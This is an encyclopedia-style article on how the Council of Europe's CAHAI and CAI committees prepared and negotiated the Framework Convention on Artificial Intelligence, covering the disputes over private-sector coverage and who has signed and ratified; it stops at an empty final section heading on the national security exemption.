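# The Council of Europe's AI committees, CAHAI and CAI, and the treaty they wrote

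## How CAHAI made the case for a treaty, 2019–2021

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, whose full title also names human rights, democracy and the rule of law, is the first legally binding international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI). The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation based in Strasbourg, adopted it on 17 May 2024. From 2019 to 2021, the council's Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) studied whether a treaty was needed and what it should contain. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), negotiated the text from 2022 and then wrote a method for assessing the risks of AI systems.

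### The Council of Europe and its treaties

The Council of Europe was founded in 1949 and has 46 member states; it had 47 until it expelled Russia in 2022. It is separate from the European Union, although every EU state belongs to both. The Council drafts treaties, which bind only the states that choose to join them, whereas the EU can pass regulations that apply directly as law in its member states. The Council's best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights enforces. The Committee of Ministers, made up of the members' foreign ministers or their deputies, makes the Council's decisions. A Parliamentary Assembly of national legislators advises the Committee.

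A state joins a treaty in two steps. It first signs, declaring its support and its intention to join. The treaty binds the state only once the state ratifies it through its own domestic procedure, which can happen years later. In the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020), CAHAI warned that a government may vote for a treaty and sign it without any duty to ratify, and that nobody can force it to ratify quickly.

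A framework convention is as binding as any other treaty, but it sets out principles and goals and leaves each state wide discretion over how to meet them, whereas an ordinary convention typically creates concrete rights and obligations. People usually cannot rely on a framework convention in court until their own state has passed a law to carry it out. The Council of Europe already had one such treaty, on the protection of national minorities.

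States outside Europe can join too, if the Committee of Ministers invites them and the existing parties agree unanimously. CAHAI's model was the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which had 64 parties in late 2020, well above the Council of Europe's membership.

### The committee

On 11 September 2019 the Committee of Ministers instructed CAHAI to examine "the feasibility and potential elements" of a legal framework for AI, on the basis of broad consultation. CAHAI therefore had to produce a feasibility study and an outline of what the framework might contain.

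The Council of Europe's *CAHAI* page lists representatives of all 47 member states of the time and of six non-voting observer states: Canada, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico and the United States. The EU, UN bodies and the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy economies) also sent representatives, as did companies, universities and civil society groups. Gregor Strojin, an adviser to the president of Slovenia's Supreme Court, chaired the committee, and Peggy Valcke, a law professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, was vice-chair. The steering bureau had seven other members, including Thomas Schneider of Switzerland, who later chaired the CAI.

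Three working groups did most of the drafting. The policy development group, under Wolfgang Teves of the German justice ministry and Zoltán Turbék of the Hungarian foreign ministry, wrote the feasibility study. The consultations and outreach group was co-chaired by Victoria Alsina of Spain and Andrey Neznamov of Russia, who was also executive director for AI regulation at the bank Sberbank. The legal frameworks group, with Valcke as a co-chair, prepared the elements of a future treaty. Outsiders also helped with the drafting. Homo Digitalis (2020), a Greek digital rights organisation, reported that its co-founder Eleftherios Chelioudakis had spent four months helping to write the feasibility study.

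### The feasibility study

When the policy development group met on 15 October 2020, two months before the study was due, members still disagreed on whether it should favour a treaty. Some objected to the draft's first chapter, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2020) of the meeting. They wanted the study to keep all options open and not mention a binding response. Others replied that a mere list of options would give the committee no guidance. Claudia Luciani, a Council of Europe director, had already told the group that member states expected concrete indications, including on a possible binding instrument.

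The group settled on a binding convention or framework convention, supplemented by "soft law", meaning guidelines and recommendations that carry no legal obligation. The final text still reflects the dispute, as its first chapter calls for a "legal response" and avoids the word "binding". The plenary adopted it online on 17 December 2020, with more than 200 people attending according to the Council of Europe's announcement, *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI*.

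CAHAI accepted that human rights treaties apply whatever the technology, but complained that they are general and that nobody had spelled out what they require of an AI system. For example, a defendant may need to inspect and challenge evidence that an AI system produced, but without an explicit rule, judges will differ on whether the right to a fair trial includes this. Similarly, CAHAI thought the ban on discrimination could give developers a duty to look for unjust bias throughout a system's life.

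CAHAI named other safeguards that had no explicit legal basis, or only a partial one: human oversight, technical robustness, transparency and explainability. The closest existing text was Convention 108+, the 2018 update of the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, which was not yet in force. It covers only personal data, and its protection against automated decisions applies only where a machine decides alone, so it may not apply if an official approves the output after a cursory review.

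Someone whose rights an AI system has violated can go to court, but the law offers much less when the harm is to society as a whole, such as damage to an election or to the legal system. Developers also lacked predictable rules, which CAHAI expected to hold back useful products and trade across borders.

The evidence for these gaps came from expert reports and close reading of legal texts. The European Court of Human Rights had no case law on AI systems, and CAHAI knew of no relevant case pending. The committee could therefore show that the existing treaties were thin on points likely to matter, but not that they had failed anyone in practice.

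CAHAI had a stronger case against the voluntary alternatives. Two consultants, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, had reviewed 116 documents on AI ethics for the committee and found agreement on generic principles but sharp disagreement over what to do. Transparency was the most common principle, but it was unclear whether it meant publishing source code, opening the training data to auditors or something else. National law was also sparse. Thirty member states had AI strategies or policies, but only four had adopted legal frameworks for particular AI systems.

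CAHAI then compared the available instruments. One option was to amend existing treaties. A protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights would express the strongest commitment, and people would not have to wait for the right case to reach the Court. But a protocol suits statements of rights better than detailed duties for developers, it would bind only the states that ratified it, and the Court was already overloaded. Updating Convention 108+ would bring in an existing network of data protection authorities. But that convention deals with personal data, so other treaties would need changes too, and states had only just finished revising it.

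A new treaty could cover the whole field in one text and give states common rules, but if those rules were too detailed, states might refuse to sign, or might sign and stifle valuable research. A framework convention would ease that problem, since the parties could agree on principles first and add protocols on specific subjects later. States might not ratify either form of treaty. CAHAI added that a treaty without support from the observer States and other international actors might fragment regulation further.

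Non-binding instruments are quick to write and easy to revise. CAHAI valued them as a supplement but thought they were not enough on their own, because they lack enforcement. States have a duty under the European Convention to protect rights, and company self-regulation cannot fulfil that duty for them.

The recommendation followed the October compromise, which combined a binding instrument for general principles with further texts for particular sectors. CAHAI left open the choice between a convention and a framework convention, and asked the ministers only for a framework that "could include" a binding instrument. It rejected voluntary rules because nobody can enforce them, but also warned against a treaty strict enough to put governments off. These concerns are in tension, because a treaty of broad principles, with no rights that people can invoke directly, is easier for governments to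 accept but harder to enforce than a stricter one.

### The consultation of 2021

The consultation ran from 30 March to 9 May 2021 and was aimed at institutions, not individuals. Most of its roughly fifty questions were multiple choice or asked respondents to rate their agreement. CAHAI received 260 responses and one written contribution, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft analysis of the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation* (2021). Of the respondents, 31 per cent came from civil society, 28 per cent from government, 20 per cent from academia and 19 per cent from business.

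At a meeting of the outreach group on 22 June, Strojin described the geographic and professional spread of respondents as very balanced, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2021). He was right about the professional spread, but 234 of the 260 respondents came from Europe, and only seven from Asia, one from South America and one from Africa. Global Partners Digital (2021), a non-governmental organisation, had urged CAHAI to offer further chances to take part, including to groups outside Europe.

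About 85 per cent of respondents disagreed that self-regulation by companies is sufficient, and 74 per cent disagreed that existing instruments are. For systems that pose a high risk with high probability, 52 per cent wanted binding law, 29 per cent a ban, 11 per cent a moratorium and 5 per cent self-regulation. Even for low risks with high probability, 58 per cent preferred binding law. ECNL's *AI policy, message delivered*, a commentary from a European non-profit law centre, treated the findings as clear support for a binding instrument. The findings show what the organisations that chose to reply wanted. But the answers about risk are weaker evidence for a Council of Europe treaty in particular, because those questions mentioned only "binding law", which a national parliament or the EU could also pass.

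The respondents divided on other points:

- **Definition of AI.** Just under half wanted a simple, technologically neutral definition. About 17 per cent wanted none, since any definition would soon be out of date, and 14 per cent preferred to focus on automated decision-making.
- **Bans.** A majority of 55 per cent would ban systems that have been proven to violate human rights or undermine democracy. A third chose "other", and some of them proposed correcting unintended violations first and withdrawing the system only if that failed.
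- **Facial recognition.** Respondents ranked its use by police among the gravest risks, but the outreach group found no clear majority for or against a ban.
- **Surveillance.** Civil society groups used the word almost two hundred times in their comments on risky applications, public bodies just under twenty times and businesses barely ten.

It is hard to tell how much difference the consultation made. It was meant to inform the legal frameworks group, but that group had already discussed a set of draft model provisions three weeks before the outreach group met to examine the analysis. Neznamov reminded members that the findings were not binding.

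Political backing mattered more, and Strojin reported it at the same meeting. He said the foreign ministers had met in Hamburg on 21 May and reaffirmed that "while keeping an open mind" the organisation was now working towards a binding instrument across all sectors. The EU had proposed its own AI regulation on 21 April. Luciani saw room for both. She said the EU's proposal rested on the internal market and the protection of personal data, while the Council of Europe could add value on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

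### The "Possible elements" paper

CAHAI adopted its outline at its last plenary, which ended on 2 December 2021. The hesitation of the year before had gone. In the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022), the committee wrote that the framework "should take the form of a legally binding transversal instrument", transversal meaning that it applies across sectors. The main recommendations were these:

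| Subject | CAHAI's recommendation |
|---|---|
| Risk | Classes such as low, high and unacceptable, with duties in proportion to the risk |
| All AI systems | Provisions on equal treatment, data governance, safety, transparency, accountability and human oversight |
| Public authorities | An effective remedy; human review of decisions and information about the AI system's role, unless overriding grounds exclude them |
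| Decisions that affect people's rights | A right to know that an AI system is involved and a right to choose contact with a human, with exceptions by law |
| Democracy | Attention to AI that shapes public opinion or deters people from speaking; deepfakes and micro-targeting left to sectoral texts |
| Whistle-blowers | Legal protection |
| Research | Freedom within limits, and "sandboxes" in which developers test systems under a regulator's supervision |
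| Civil liability | Further study of whether states need a common approach |
| Supervision | Duties on states to ensure compliance; a committee of the parties; independent, properly funded national authorities as a point to consider |
| Impact assessment | A non-binding model beside the treaty, with a full assessment only where a first review finds clear signs of risk |

The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, supported the work on impact assessment with a detailed proposal, *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI* (2022).

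In its feasibility study, CAHAI noted that public bodies buy many of their AI systems from companies, whose commercial interests do not always match those of society. It therefore thought a legal structure that obliges companies to comply "may be appropriate". In its later outline of the treaty, CAHAI plainly recommended covering AI systems from design to use, whether a company or a public body was behind them. It repeated the point for the treaty's purpose and fundamental principles. The outline included no exemption for business and gave states no choice about whether to cover companies. Coverage of companies later became the most contested issue in the negotiations.

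CAHAI also wanted the treaty to allow full or partial bans on AI applications. It drew attention to social scoring that determines access to essential services, and to biometric systems that identify people or infer their emotions, especially where they lead to mass surveillance. A ban would be allowed only if the risk had been objectively found unacceptable and no other measure would be equally effective, and states should be able to lift it once the risk had fallen. The committee did not name any application that the treaty itself should prohibit outright.

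CAHAI tended to favour a mixture of direct rights for individuals and duties on states, "where feasible and necessary". Under the feasibility study's definitions, direct rights are characteristic of an ordinary convention. The outline therefore leaned towards a stronger kind of treaty than the framework convention that was eventually negotiated.

The treaty could not cover national defence, because the Council of Europe's founding Statute places it outside the organisation's remit. CAHAI left open whether the treaty should cover national security or "dual use" systems, which have both civilian and military applications. It wrote that both needed further consideration, given the "possible difficulties". It left the decision to the negotiators, so the treaty might or might not cover intelligence services and much of border and counter-terrorism work.

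CAHAI also recommended that the treaty be open to states outside Europe that shared the Council of Europe's standards. It pointed again to the Budapest Convention, which by then had 66 parties, and argued that wider membership would give companies and researchers the same rules across borders. The outline went to the Committee of Ministers, whose deputies had it on their agenda for 16 February 2022.

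## Who negotiated the treaty and who was kept out, 2022–2024

The CAI took over from CAHAI in January 2022. Its terms of reference, reproduced on Digital Watch's page *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, required it to "establish an international negotiation process" and draw up a legal framework for AI that was based on the Council of Europe's standards and "conducive to innovation". The terms allowed for a binding treaty but did not require one. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on seven interviews, mostly with participants in the talks, dates the ministers' mandate to negotiate a binding agreement to June 2022.

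### The seats at the table

Only the 46 member states could vote, with one vote each. The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* page names eleven non-member states that took part in the negotiation: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Japan, Israel and the Holy See, which had all been observers at CAHAI, and Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay. Cameroon, Ecuador and Ghana joined the committee later. The EU and other international organisations also sent representatives. China, India and Russia were absent.

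Hoxtell counts another 68 representatives from civil society, universities and industry, including some from Meta, Microsoft, IBM and the International Chamber of Commerce. An organisation without observer status had to apply for it, and the member states had to agree by consensus. Hoxtell thinks this rule probably kept the number of outside participants down, but the committee admitted all six candidates it heard in its early meetings, two in September 2022 and four in January 2023.

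According to Hoxtell, the European Commission, which is the EU's executive, and the United States dominated the talks, although neither had a vote. The Commission spoke for 27 member states that could vote. The United States had leverage because the governments that wanted a treaty with global reach needed its signature, and it used that leverage openly in January 2024. Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), a law firm's briefing, reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened to stay out in a dispute over whether the treaty should cover companies. Of the five, only the United Kingdom had a vote.

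Thomas Schneider, an ambassador and deputy director of the Swiss Federal Office of Communications, chaired the CAI from its first plenary, on 4–6 April 2022, until September 2024. Mario Hernández Ramos of Spain then succeeded him, and Schneider became vice-chair.

### Waiting for the EU

Schneider and the secretariat, the Council of Europe's permanent staff, prepared a first text, which they called the zero draft. It followed most of CAHAI's outline and included a right to human review of certain decisions. It also defined some practices that states might prohibit, such as certain kinds of social scoring and emotion recognition. The committee gave it a preliminary reading at the second plenary, on 21–23 September 2022.

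The EU's member states, which made up more than half of the voting members, could not take an official position on the draft. In August, the Commission had written to tell them to refrain from engaging further, according to a Euractiv report quoted in Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. At the September plenary, the EU delegation explained that neither the member states nor the Commission could take a position until EU governments had authorised negotiations. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on the plenary adds that the EU thought it could still ask questions.

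The delay had a legal basis, since a treaty on AI might affect EU rules and the Commission needed authority to negotiate on them. It was also tactical, because the EU was still writing its own AI Act, a regulation that sets duties for AI systems according to their risk, and the Commission did not want the treaty to conflict with it. Hoxtell's interviewees said that Commission officials deliberately slowed the Strasbourg talks. The officials also wanted to carry the AI Act's ideas into the treaty, which was easier once those ideas had settled. CADE's *Civil society organisations urge EU not to delay development* reports that eight civil society groups urged the EU not to hold up the work.

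EU governments gave the Commission its negotiating mandate on 21 November 2022. From then on, the Commission coordinated EU member states tightly, invoking their duty of loyal cooperation under EU law. Some other delegations resented the wait, and serious negotiation did not begin until spring 2023.

The timetable slipped as a result. In January 2023 Claudia Luciani, the Council of Europe director, reminded the committee that talks were due to end by September, but Schneider's plan at the same meeting was to finish on 15 November. The committee met six times that year and published a revised zero draft in February, a consolidated draft in July and the result of the second reading in December. The EU institutions reached a deal on the AI Act that month. The CAI finished the treaty at its tenth plenary, on 11–14 March 2024.

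The final text commits states to broad principles such as human dignity, equality, privacy, transparency and accountability. States must provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system significantly affects, and must assess and reduce risks. The treaty creates no new human rights. The zero draft had defined practices that states might prohibit, but the treaty leaves bans and moratoria to national authorities.

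### The closed drafting group

At its September 2022 plenary, the committee also changed how it worked. Some delegations wanted a smaller group to write the text and wanted to tell the public about the text only after its main elements had been agreed. Others preferred several working groups in parallel, which sceptics thought too hard to coordinate. The committee set up a single drafting group, open only to "potential Parties" to the treaty. This rule admitted the observer States and the EU but excluded every NGO, company and university.

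Euractiv reported in January 2023 that the United States had asked for this arrangement so that countries' positions would not become public. Its anonymous sources also said that the committee had never formally made the decision. They said the secretariat, which wanted the United States to sign the treaty, wrote the American proposal into the minutes under pressure from Washington.

The Council of Europe's list of decisions (2022) includes the drafting group, but this cannot refute the allegation because the secretariat also produced the official documents. In January, the committee declined to undo the decision, so the closed group then had the members' consent, whatever had happened in September.

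Hoxtell found that the United Kingdom and some EU states, like the United States, pushed for confidentiality, and that the Commission first favoured letting civil society in but then gave way. Officials told Hoxtell that a states-only group would work faster and that governments would speak more candidly there. They also complained that leaks of information and negotiating positions had made the talks harder. In Swissinfo's *AI regulation*, an article from early 2024, Schneider similarly said that delegates needed "an environment they feel comfortable in" to compromise and then convince their governments that they had done all they could.

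Six of the excluded organisations wrote to Schneider before the January 2023 plenary. They included AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials, Homo Digitalis and the Conference of INGOs, which has a special status at the Council of Europe. They asked to join the drafting group or at least to sit in silently. At the plenary, four member states' delegations supported closer observation, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023). The committee noted the concerns but kept its decision.

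Schneider offered them a procedure instead. A plenary would come before and after every meeting of the drafting group. Observers could propose wording at the plenary before the meeting, and a few days after the meeting they would receive the new text with an explanation of the changes. They could then comment until the end of the next plenary. He pointed out that CAHAI had already involved outside groups extensively and that the zero draft drew on that work.

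The procedure worked less well in practice. Hoxtell reports that the drafting group's documents were confidential, so organisations could not consult their own members about them. They had little time to comment, and civil society groups often repeated their written points aloud in the plenary to make sure governments acknowledged them. Participants told Swissinfo that NGOs could not correct a compromise once governments had agreed on it. This is a serious weakness, since delegations that have just traded concessions have little reason to reopen them for groups that were not in the room.

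Companies had less to complain about. They realised early that the treaty would consist of general principles and place no new direct duties on them. Their attendance at plenaries fell considerably after July 2023.

Civil society groups do claim some successes. Hoxtell credits them with three:

- a requirement in Article 16 to assess AI systems' impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law;
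- language on environmental impact assessment in the explanatory report, a commentary published with the treaty;
- wording that national security activities, which the treaty exempts, should still respect international human rights law.

A government negotiator also told Hoxtell that the groups' arguments had changed delegations' positions. The groups may have protected or strengthened the impact assessment duty in Article 16, but they did not introduce it during the negotiation. CAHAI had recommended impact assessment in 2021, and the zero draft had a chapter on it before the drafting group existed. The environmental language is in the commentary, which helps courts interpret the treaty but does not bind states.

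### Had the Council of Europe done it differently before?

The critics' best evidence was the Council of Europe's own practice. In Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023), Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes contrasted the CAI with the drafting of Convention 108+, the modernised data protection treaty. Civil society had sat at the table then and helped to shape the result. They thought the CAI had instead copied the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, whose main concern was cooperation between police forces. (Swissinfo makes the comparison with 108+ too, but dates it to 1981, the year of the original Convention 108.)

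Schneider replied to the protesters that involving outside groups had never meant opening "every single step and discussion" to everyone. Governments do often negotiate partly in private, but the reply does not address Convention 108+, a treaty on digital technology that the Council of Europe negotiated with NGOs in the room. The comparison is imperfect, because Convention 108+ updated an existing treaty, while the CAI had to write a new one with a reluctant United States among the negotiators.

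Hickok, Rotenberg and Caunes also argued that closed drafting was at odds with the CAI's terms of reference, and Hoxtell agrees. The terms require an "inclusive consultation process", but they ask the committee only to help, "where relevant", to strengthen civil society's "meaningful participation". Because the CAI circulated drafts and held plenaries, it could say it had consulted. The stronger complaint is that the CAI was less open than CAHAI, where civil society observers had attended every meeting for two years, and that it excluded them from drafting just as negotiations over the text began.

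Rotenberg's think tank, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, was one of the six organisations that had written to Schneider, so he was arguing on behalf of his own organisation. The excluded groups were also worried about the treaty's content. In Access Now's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023), published two weeks after the January plenary, observers asked the negotiators to treat CAHAI's outline as the baseline and to strengthen its protection of human rights.

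### Schneider and the case for a global treaty

Criticism of the chair became more personal as the talks went on. Sources told Euractiv that Schneider and the secretariat had not been neutral, pushing the arguments of the United States and other observer States while setting contrary ones aside. The Swiss delegation's support for the American proposal on companies, known as the opt-in model, added to the suspicion. Euractiv also suggested that Switzerland wanted a diplomatic success to help Alain Berset, a former Swiss minister, become Secretary General of the Council of Europe.

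Schneider called the charge of bias unfair. "All sides accuse me of not giving their position enough attention," he told Swissinfo. He described himself as a moderator who could not voice his own opinion, and said that when in doubt he included a proposed amendment in the document even if he was sure it would fail. He said he had spoken to Berset two or three times in 13 years.

The evidence that the chair was biased is weak, since it comes from unnamed people in a contentious negotiation, but complaints from every side do not prove that the chair was neutral either. Hoxtell's interviews confirm that the United States had great influence, which it would have had under any chair because so many governments wanted it to sign. The United States also lost an important argument with the EU over national security.

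Schneider said he wanted a treaty for as many states as possible, from all regions. He argued that other countries would not sign a text written only for Europe's needs, and that the negotiators had to consider other cultures and legal systems. He said Europe would remain a "closed club" without the countries that have the largest AI industries. Jan Kleijssen, then a Council of Europe director, had made a related argument in September 2022. He saw a rare chance to set global standards and warned that undemocratic states might otherwise set them.

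Swissinfo objected that the terms of reference call for "a global view of the subject" and contain nothing about collecting as many signatures as possible. That is correct, but others in the negotiations shared Schneider's aim. Non-European delegations asked for a global text in September 2022. According to Hoxtell, the Commission and many EU states, including Germany, France and Spain, also cared more about wide participation than about an ambitious text. They had less to lose than others from a weak treaty because the AI Act would apply in the EU anyway. People in states without such a law had more reason to want strict terms, and civil society groups, which pressed for strict terms, were outside the drafting group.

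### Who has joined

The Committee of Ministers opened the treaty for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Ten signatories joined that day, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. By June 2026 there were 21, as the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* page shows:

| | Signed in September 2024 | Signed later |
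|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members | Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom | Montenegro (2024); Liechtenstein, Switzerland, Ukraine, Bosnia and Herzegovina (2025); Armenia, North Macedonia, Albania (2026) |
| States outside the Council of Europe | Israel, United States | Canada, Japan, Uruguay (2025) |
| International organisations | European Union | |

The EU signed the treaty on behalf of its 27 member states, none of which has signed separately. Fifteen of the other 19 Council of Europe members have signed. Five of the eleven states that negotiated without being Council of Europe members have also signed, while Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru have not. No state from outside the negotiation has joined.

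Far fewer have ratified the treaty. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the EU ratified on 15 May 2026. Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) page for that month. Its November page lists no further ratifications.

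The treaty enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The EU and Bosnia and Herzegovina have ratified it, but the EU is not a member state and does not count towards the three. The treaty therefore needs at least three more ratifications, including two from member states. Since the EU ratified for its 27 states, the missing ratifications will probably have to come from members outside the EU, such as Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

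The United States signed the treaty under President Biden but has not ratified it. Ratification requires the president's agreement and a two-thirds majority in the Senate. According to Swissinfo, American lawmakers already thought ratification unlikely in early 2024. Hoxtell judged it "highly unlikely" under the Trump administration. Schneider had not counted on an American signature. He said that a signature would send a strong signal, and that American participation in the talks mattered to other countries.

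The negotiators wanted the treaty to have global reach. So far, five countries outside Europe have signed it and none of them has ratified it. It may be too early to call this a failure, since the Budapest Convention took two decades to build up its membership. But the negotiators accepted a looser text partly to win over the United States, which had more influence on that text than any other state and is now among the least likely to be bound by it.

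## Whom the treaty binds: companies, national security and defence

The treaty places duties on the states that join it and on the EU, but none directly on companies. Most of its articles require each party to "adopt or maintain measures" for a given purpose. A party can therefore rely on laws it already has, according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). Administrative guidance and agreements with industry can also count as measures. Parties should do more where harm is more likely or more severe.

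### What a party must do

The Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), which the CAI finished in March 2024, sets out its main provisions in Chapters II to VI. It requires each party to keep AI activities consistent with its existing human rights obligations and to try to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions. It also lists seven principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation.

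If an AI system violates someone's human rights, the party must make an effective remedy available, to the extent that its international obligations already require one. If a system could significantly affect human rights, the party must ensure that the system is documented, that affected people can get enough information to contest a decision where appropriate, and that they can complain to a competent authority.

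Article 16 requires parties to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks throughout a system's life, including monitoring and, where appropriate, testing before first use. Each party must also "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty names no such uses, so each party decides which, if any, qualify.

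A Conference of the Parties will review how the treaty works. Every party must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can identify problems and make recommendations that are not legally binding. Each party must also have at least one domestic mechanism to oversee compliance.

### What Article 3 covers and leaves out

Article 3 sets out which AI activities these duties cover. Public authorities at every level, from municipal to supranational, must comply with the whole treaty, as must private actors working on their behalf, such as a company that provides a public service under contract. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, writes that this follows general international law, under which a state is responsible for bodies that exercise its powers. She expects disputes about which private actors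 are "acting on behalf" of an authority, because lawyers disagree on what counts as a public power.

For all other private actors, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. When it signs or ratifies, it must declare whether it will apply Chapters II to VI to these actors or take "other appropriate measures", and it can amend that declaration at any time. According to the explanatory report, merely acknowledging the risks is not enough, but a party need not pass new laws and may use voluntary measures. The drafters expected states that choose other measures to develop their approach as their regulation of companies evolves.

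A party "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to activities related to protecting its national security interests, whoever carries them out, but it may choose to do so. The treaty still covers ordinary police work as long as national security is not at stake, and dual-use systems insofar as their intended use is unrelated to national security.

Research and development are exempt until a system becomes available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once developers release a system, its earlier design and development must in principle comply with the treaty too. Civil society groups wanted firm duties from the earliest research, according to Hoxtell, but governments feared these would stifle innovation.

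The treaty does not cover national defence at all. The negotiators took the wording of this exclusion from the Council of Europe's Statute, which CAHAI had already accepted as a limit.

### The dispute over companies

The chair's early drafts covered companies. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from January of that year, applied to AI systems "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". Statewatch described the original zero draft of June 2022 as limited to the public sector, but Stoyanova cites that draft's scope article as covering both public and private actors.

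By July the drafters had removed the phrase about private actors and the definitions of AI providers and users. Stoyanova sees this as the end of direct regulation of companies. But the new scope article, in the Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023), did not exclude companies. It covered any AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, without distinguishing between public and private.

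The negotiators had still not agreed in December. The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) set out three options, without naming the states behind them:

- Option A kept the July approach and made no distinction between public and private actors.
- Option B applied the treaty to public authorities and those acting for them. For private entities, each party would only "take appropriate steps".
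- Option C had the same wide scope as Option A, but a separate clause asked parties to address private-sector risks "progressively".

None of these options left companies out or let a state exempt them by declaration. *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024), a report for the Parliamentary Assembly's legal affairs committee, states that clauses of that kind appeared in the version that went to the final plenary in March 2024. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir of Iceland had attended several CAI plenaries for the Assembly.

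By then the argument was between two models. Under the opt-in model, the treaty would cover public authorities by default and companies only where a state chose to include them. Under the opt-out model, it would cover companies by default, but each state could exempt them.

The United States insisted on an opt-in model for companies. Hoxtell reports that it made clear from the beginning that it could accept binding rules only on government use of AI, including use by contractors. Congress was still debating AI regulation, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies, so American negotiators had little authority to make promises about companies. An opt-out would also have let the United States exempt its companies, but it would have faced the embarrassment of doing so openly in a human rights treaty.

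Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position and also wanted a flexible text that many states could join. In its comments of September 2022, the United Kingdom also expressed concern about the burden on companies. Statewatch noted that the United Kingdom, unlike several other delegations, did not ask in these comments for the treaty to cover the private sector. The argument about membership has some support, since fewer states tend to ratify human rights treaties with rigid terms, according to the Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty*.

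The European Commission wanted the opt-out model. It argued that AI can threaten human rights whether a ministry or a company uses it, and the treaty should make clear that both have responsibilities. The model also matched the EU's AI Act, which binds both. A coalition of civil society groups went further in ARTICLE 19's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators*, asking for equal coverage of the public and private sectors, with no carve-out for companies.

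Another letter, to US Secretary of State Antony Blinken, proposed that if parts of the treaty conflicted with American law, the United States could take an exception to those parts instead of asking every other country to give up safeguards. This answers the legal objection well, since a national exception would have protected American companies just as effectively. But it does not answer the political objection, because the US government hoped to avoid an open exception.

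In March 2024 Politico quoted a former negotiator who compared exempting companies to suspending safety measures at nuclear plants "when privately run". Sumability's *U.S. Seeks Exemptions From AI Ethics Rules, Risking Treaty Talks*, a summary of the story, does not name the negotiator. The comparison would suit Gregor Strojin, whose committee had recommended covering companies, but there is no good evidence that he made it. It works as an argument against the view that private AI is less dangerous, but less well against the American position, which was mainly about who had the authority to regulate companies.

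In January 2024 the EU was preparing to resist a carve-out for companies, according to a Euractiv headline in CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence*. Washington was still pushing to exempt its companies in the week of the final plenary, according to CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption*. According to the National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?*, the EU offered a time-limited opt-out, but this failed. The drafting group settled on the present wording at the very end, and Ævarsdóttir complained that the plenary had no time to debate it properly.

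### How far the result is opt-in

Hoxtell and the National Law Review both conclude that the opt-in model won. This is true of the detailed rules in Chapters II to VI, which apply to ordinary companies only if a state chooses. But a pure opt-in model would have let a state ignore the private sector entirely, whereas Article 3 requires it to address AI risks in that sector, declare how it will do so and report on what it has done. The Commission had argued successfully for the declaration, and Ævarsdóttir regarded the reporting duty as compensation for the weaker coverage of companies.

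The main weakness is the phrase "other appropriate measures". Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) objects that neither the treaty nor the explanatory report clarifies what these measures can be. That objection is slightly too strong, because the report mentions administrative and voluntary measures. But the report sets no minimum, so a state could argue that a voluntary code of conduct is enough.

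Stoyanova finds it hard to tell the two choices apart, since the treaty gives states wide discretion under both. She argues that states have a positive obligation to regulate private actors either way. The choice could still matter a great deal to someone harmed by a company's system, because only a state that applies Chapters II to VI has promised documentation, a complaints procedure and risk management for private systems. Unless a state opts in to these rules, the treaty binds it only to a general aim for private systems.

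By June 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed declarations from only three of the 21 signatories. When Norway signed in September 2024, it declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. The EU declared when it ratified in May 2026 that it would do the same through the AI Act, supported by other EU law. Ukraine's declaration, made when it signed in May 2025, chose "other appropriate measures" but did not name any. If that is acceptable, a state may declare which option it has chosen without saying what it plans to do.

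### Who wanted the national security exemption?

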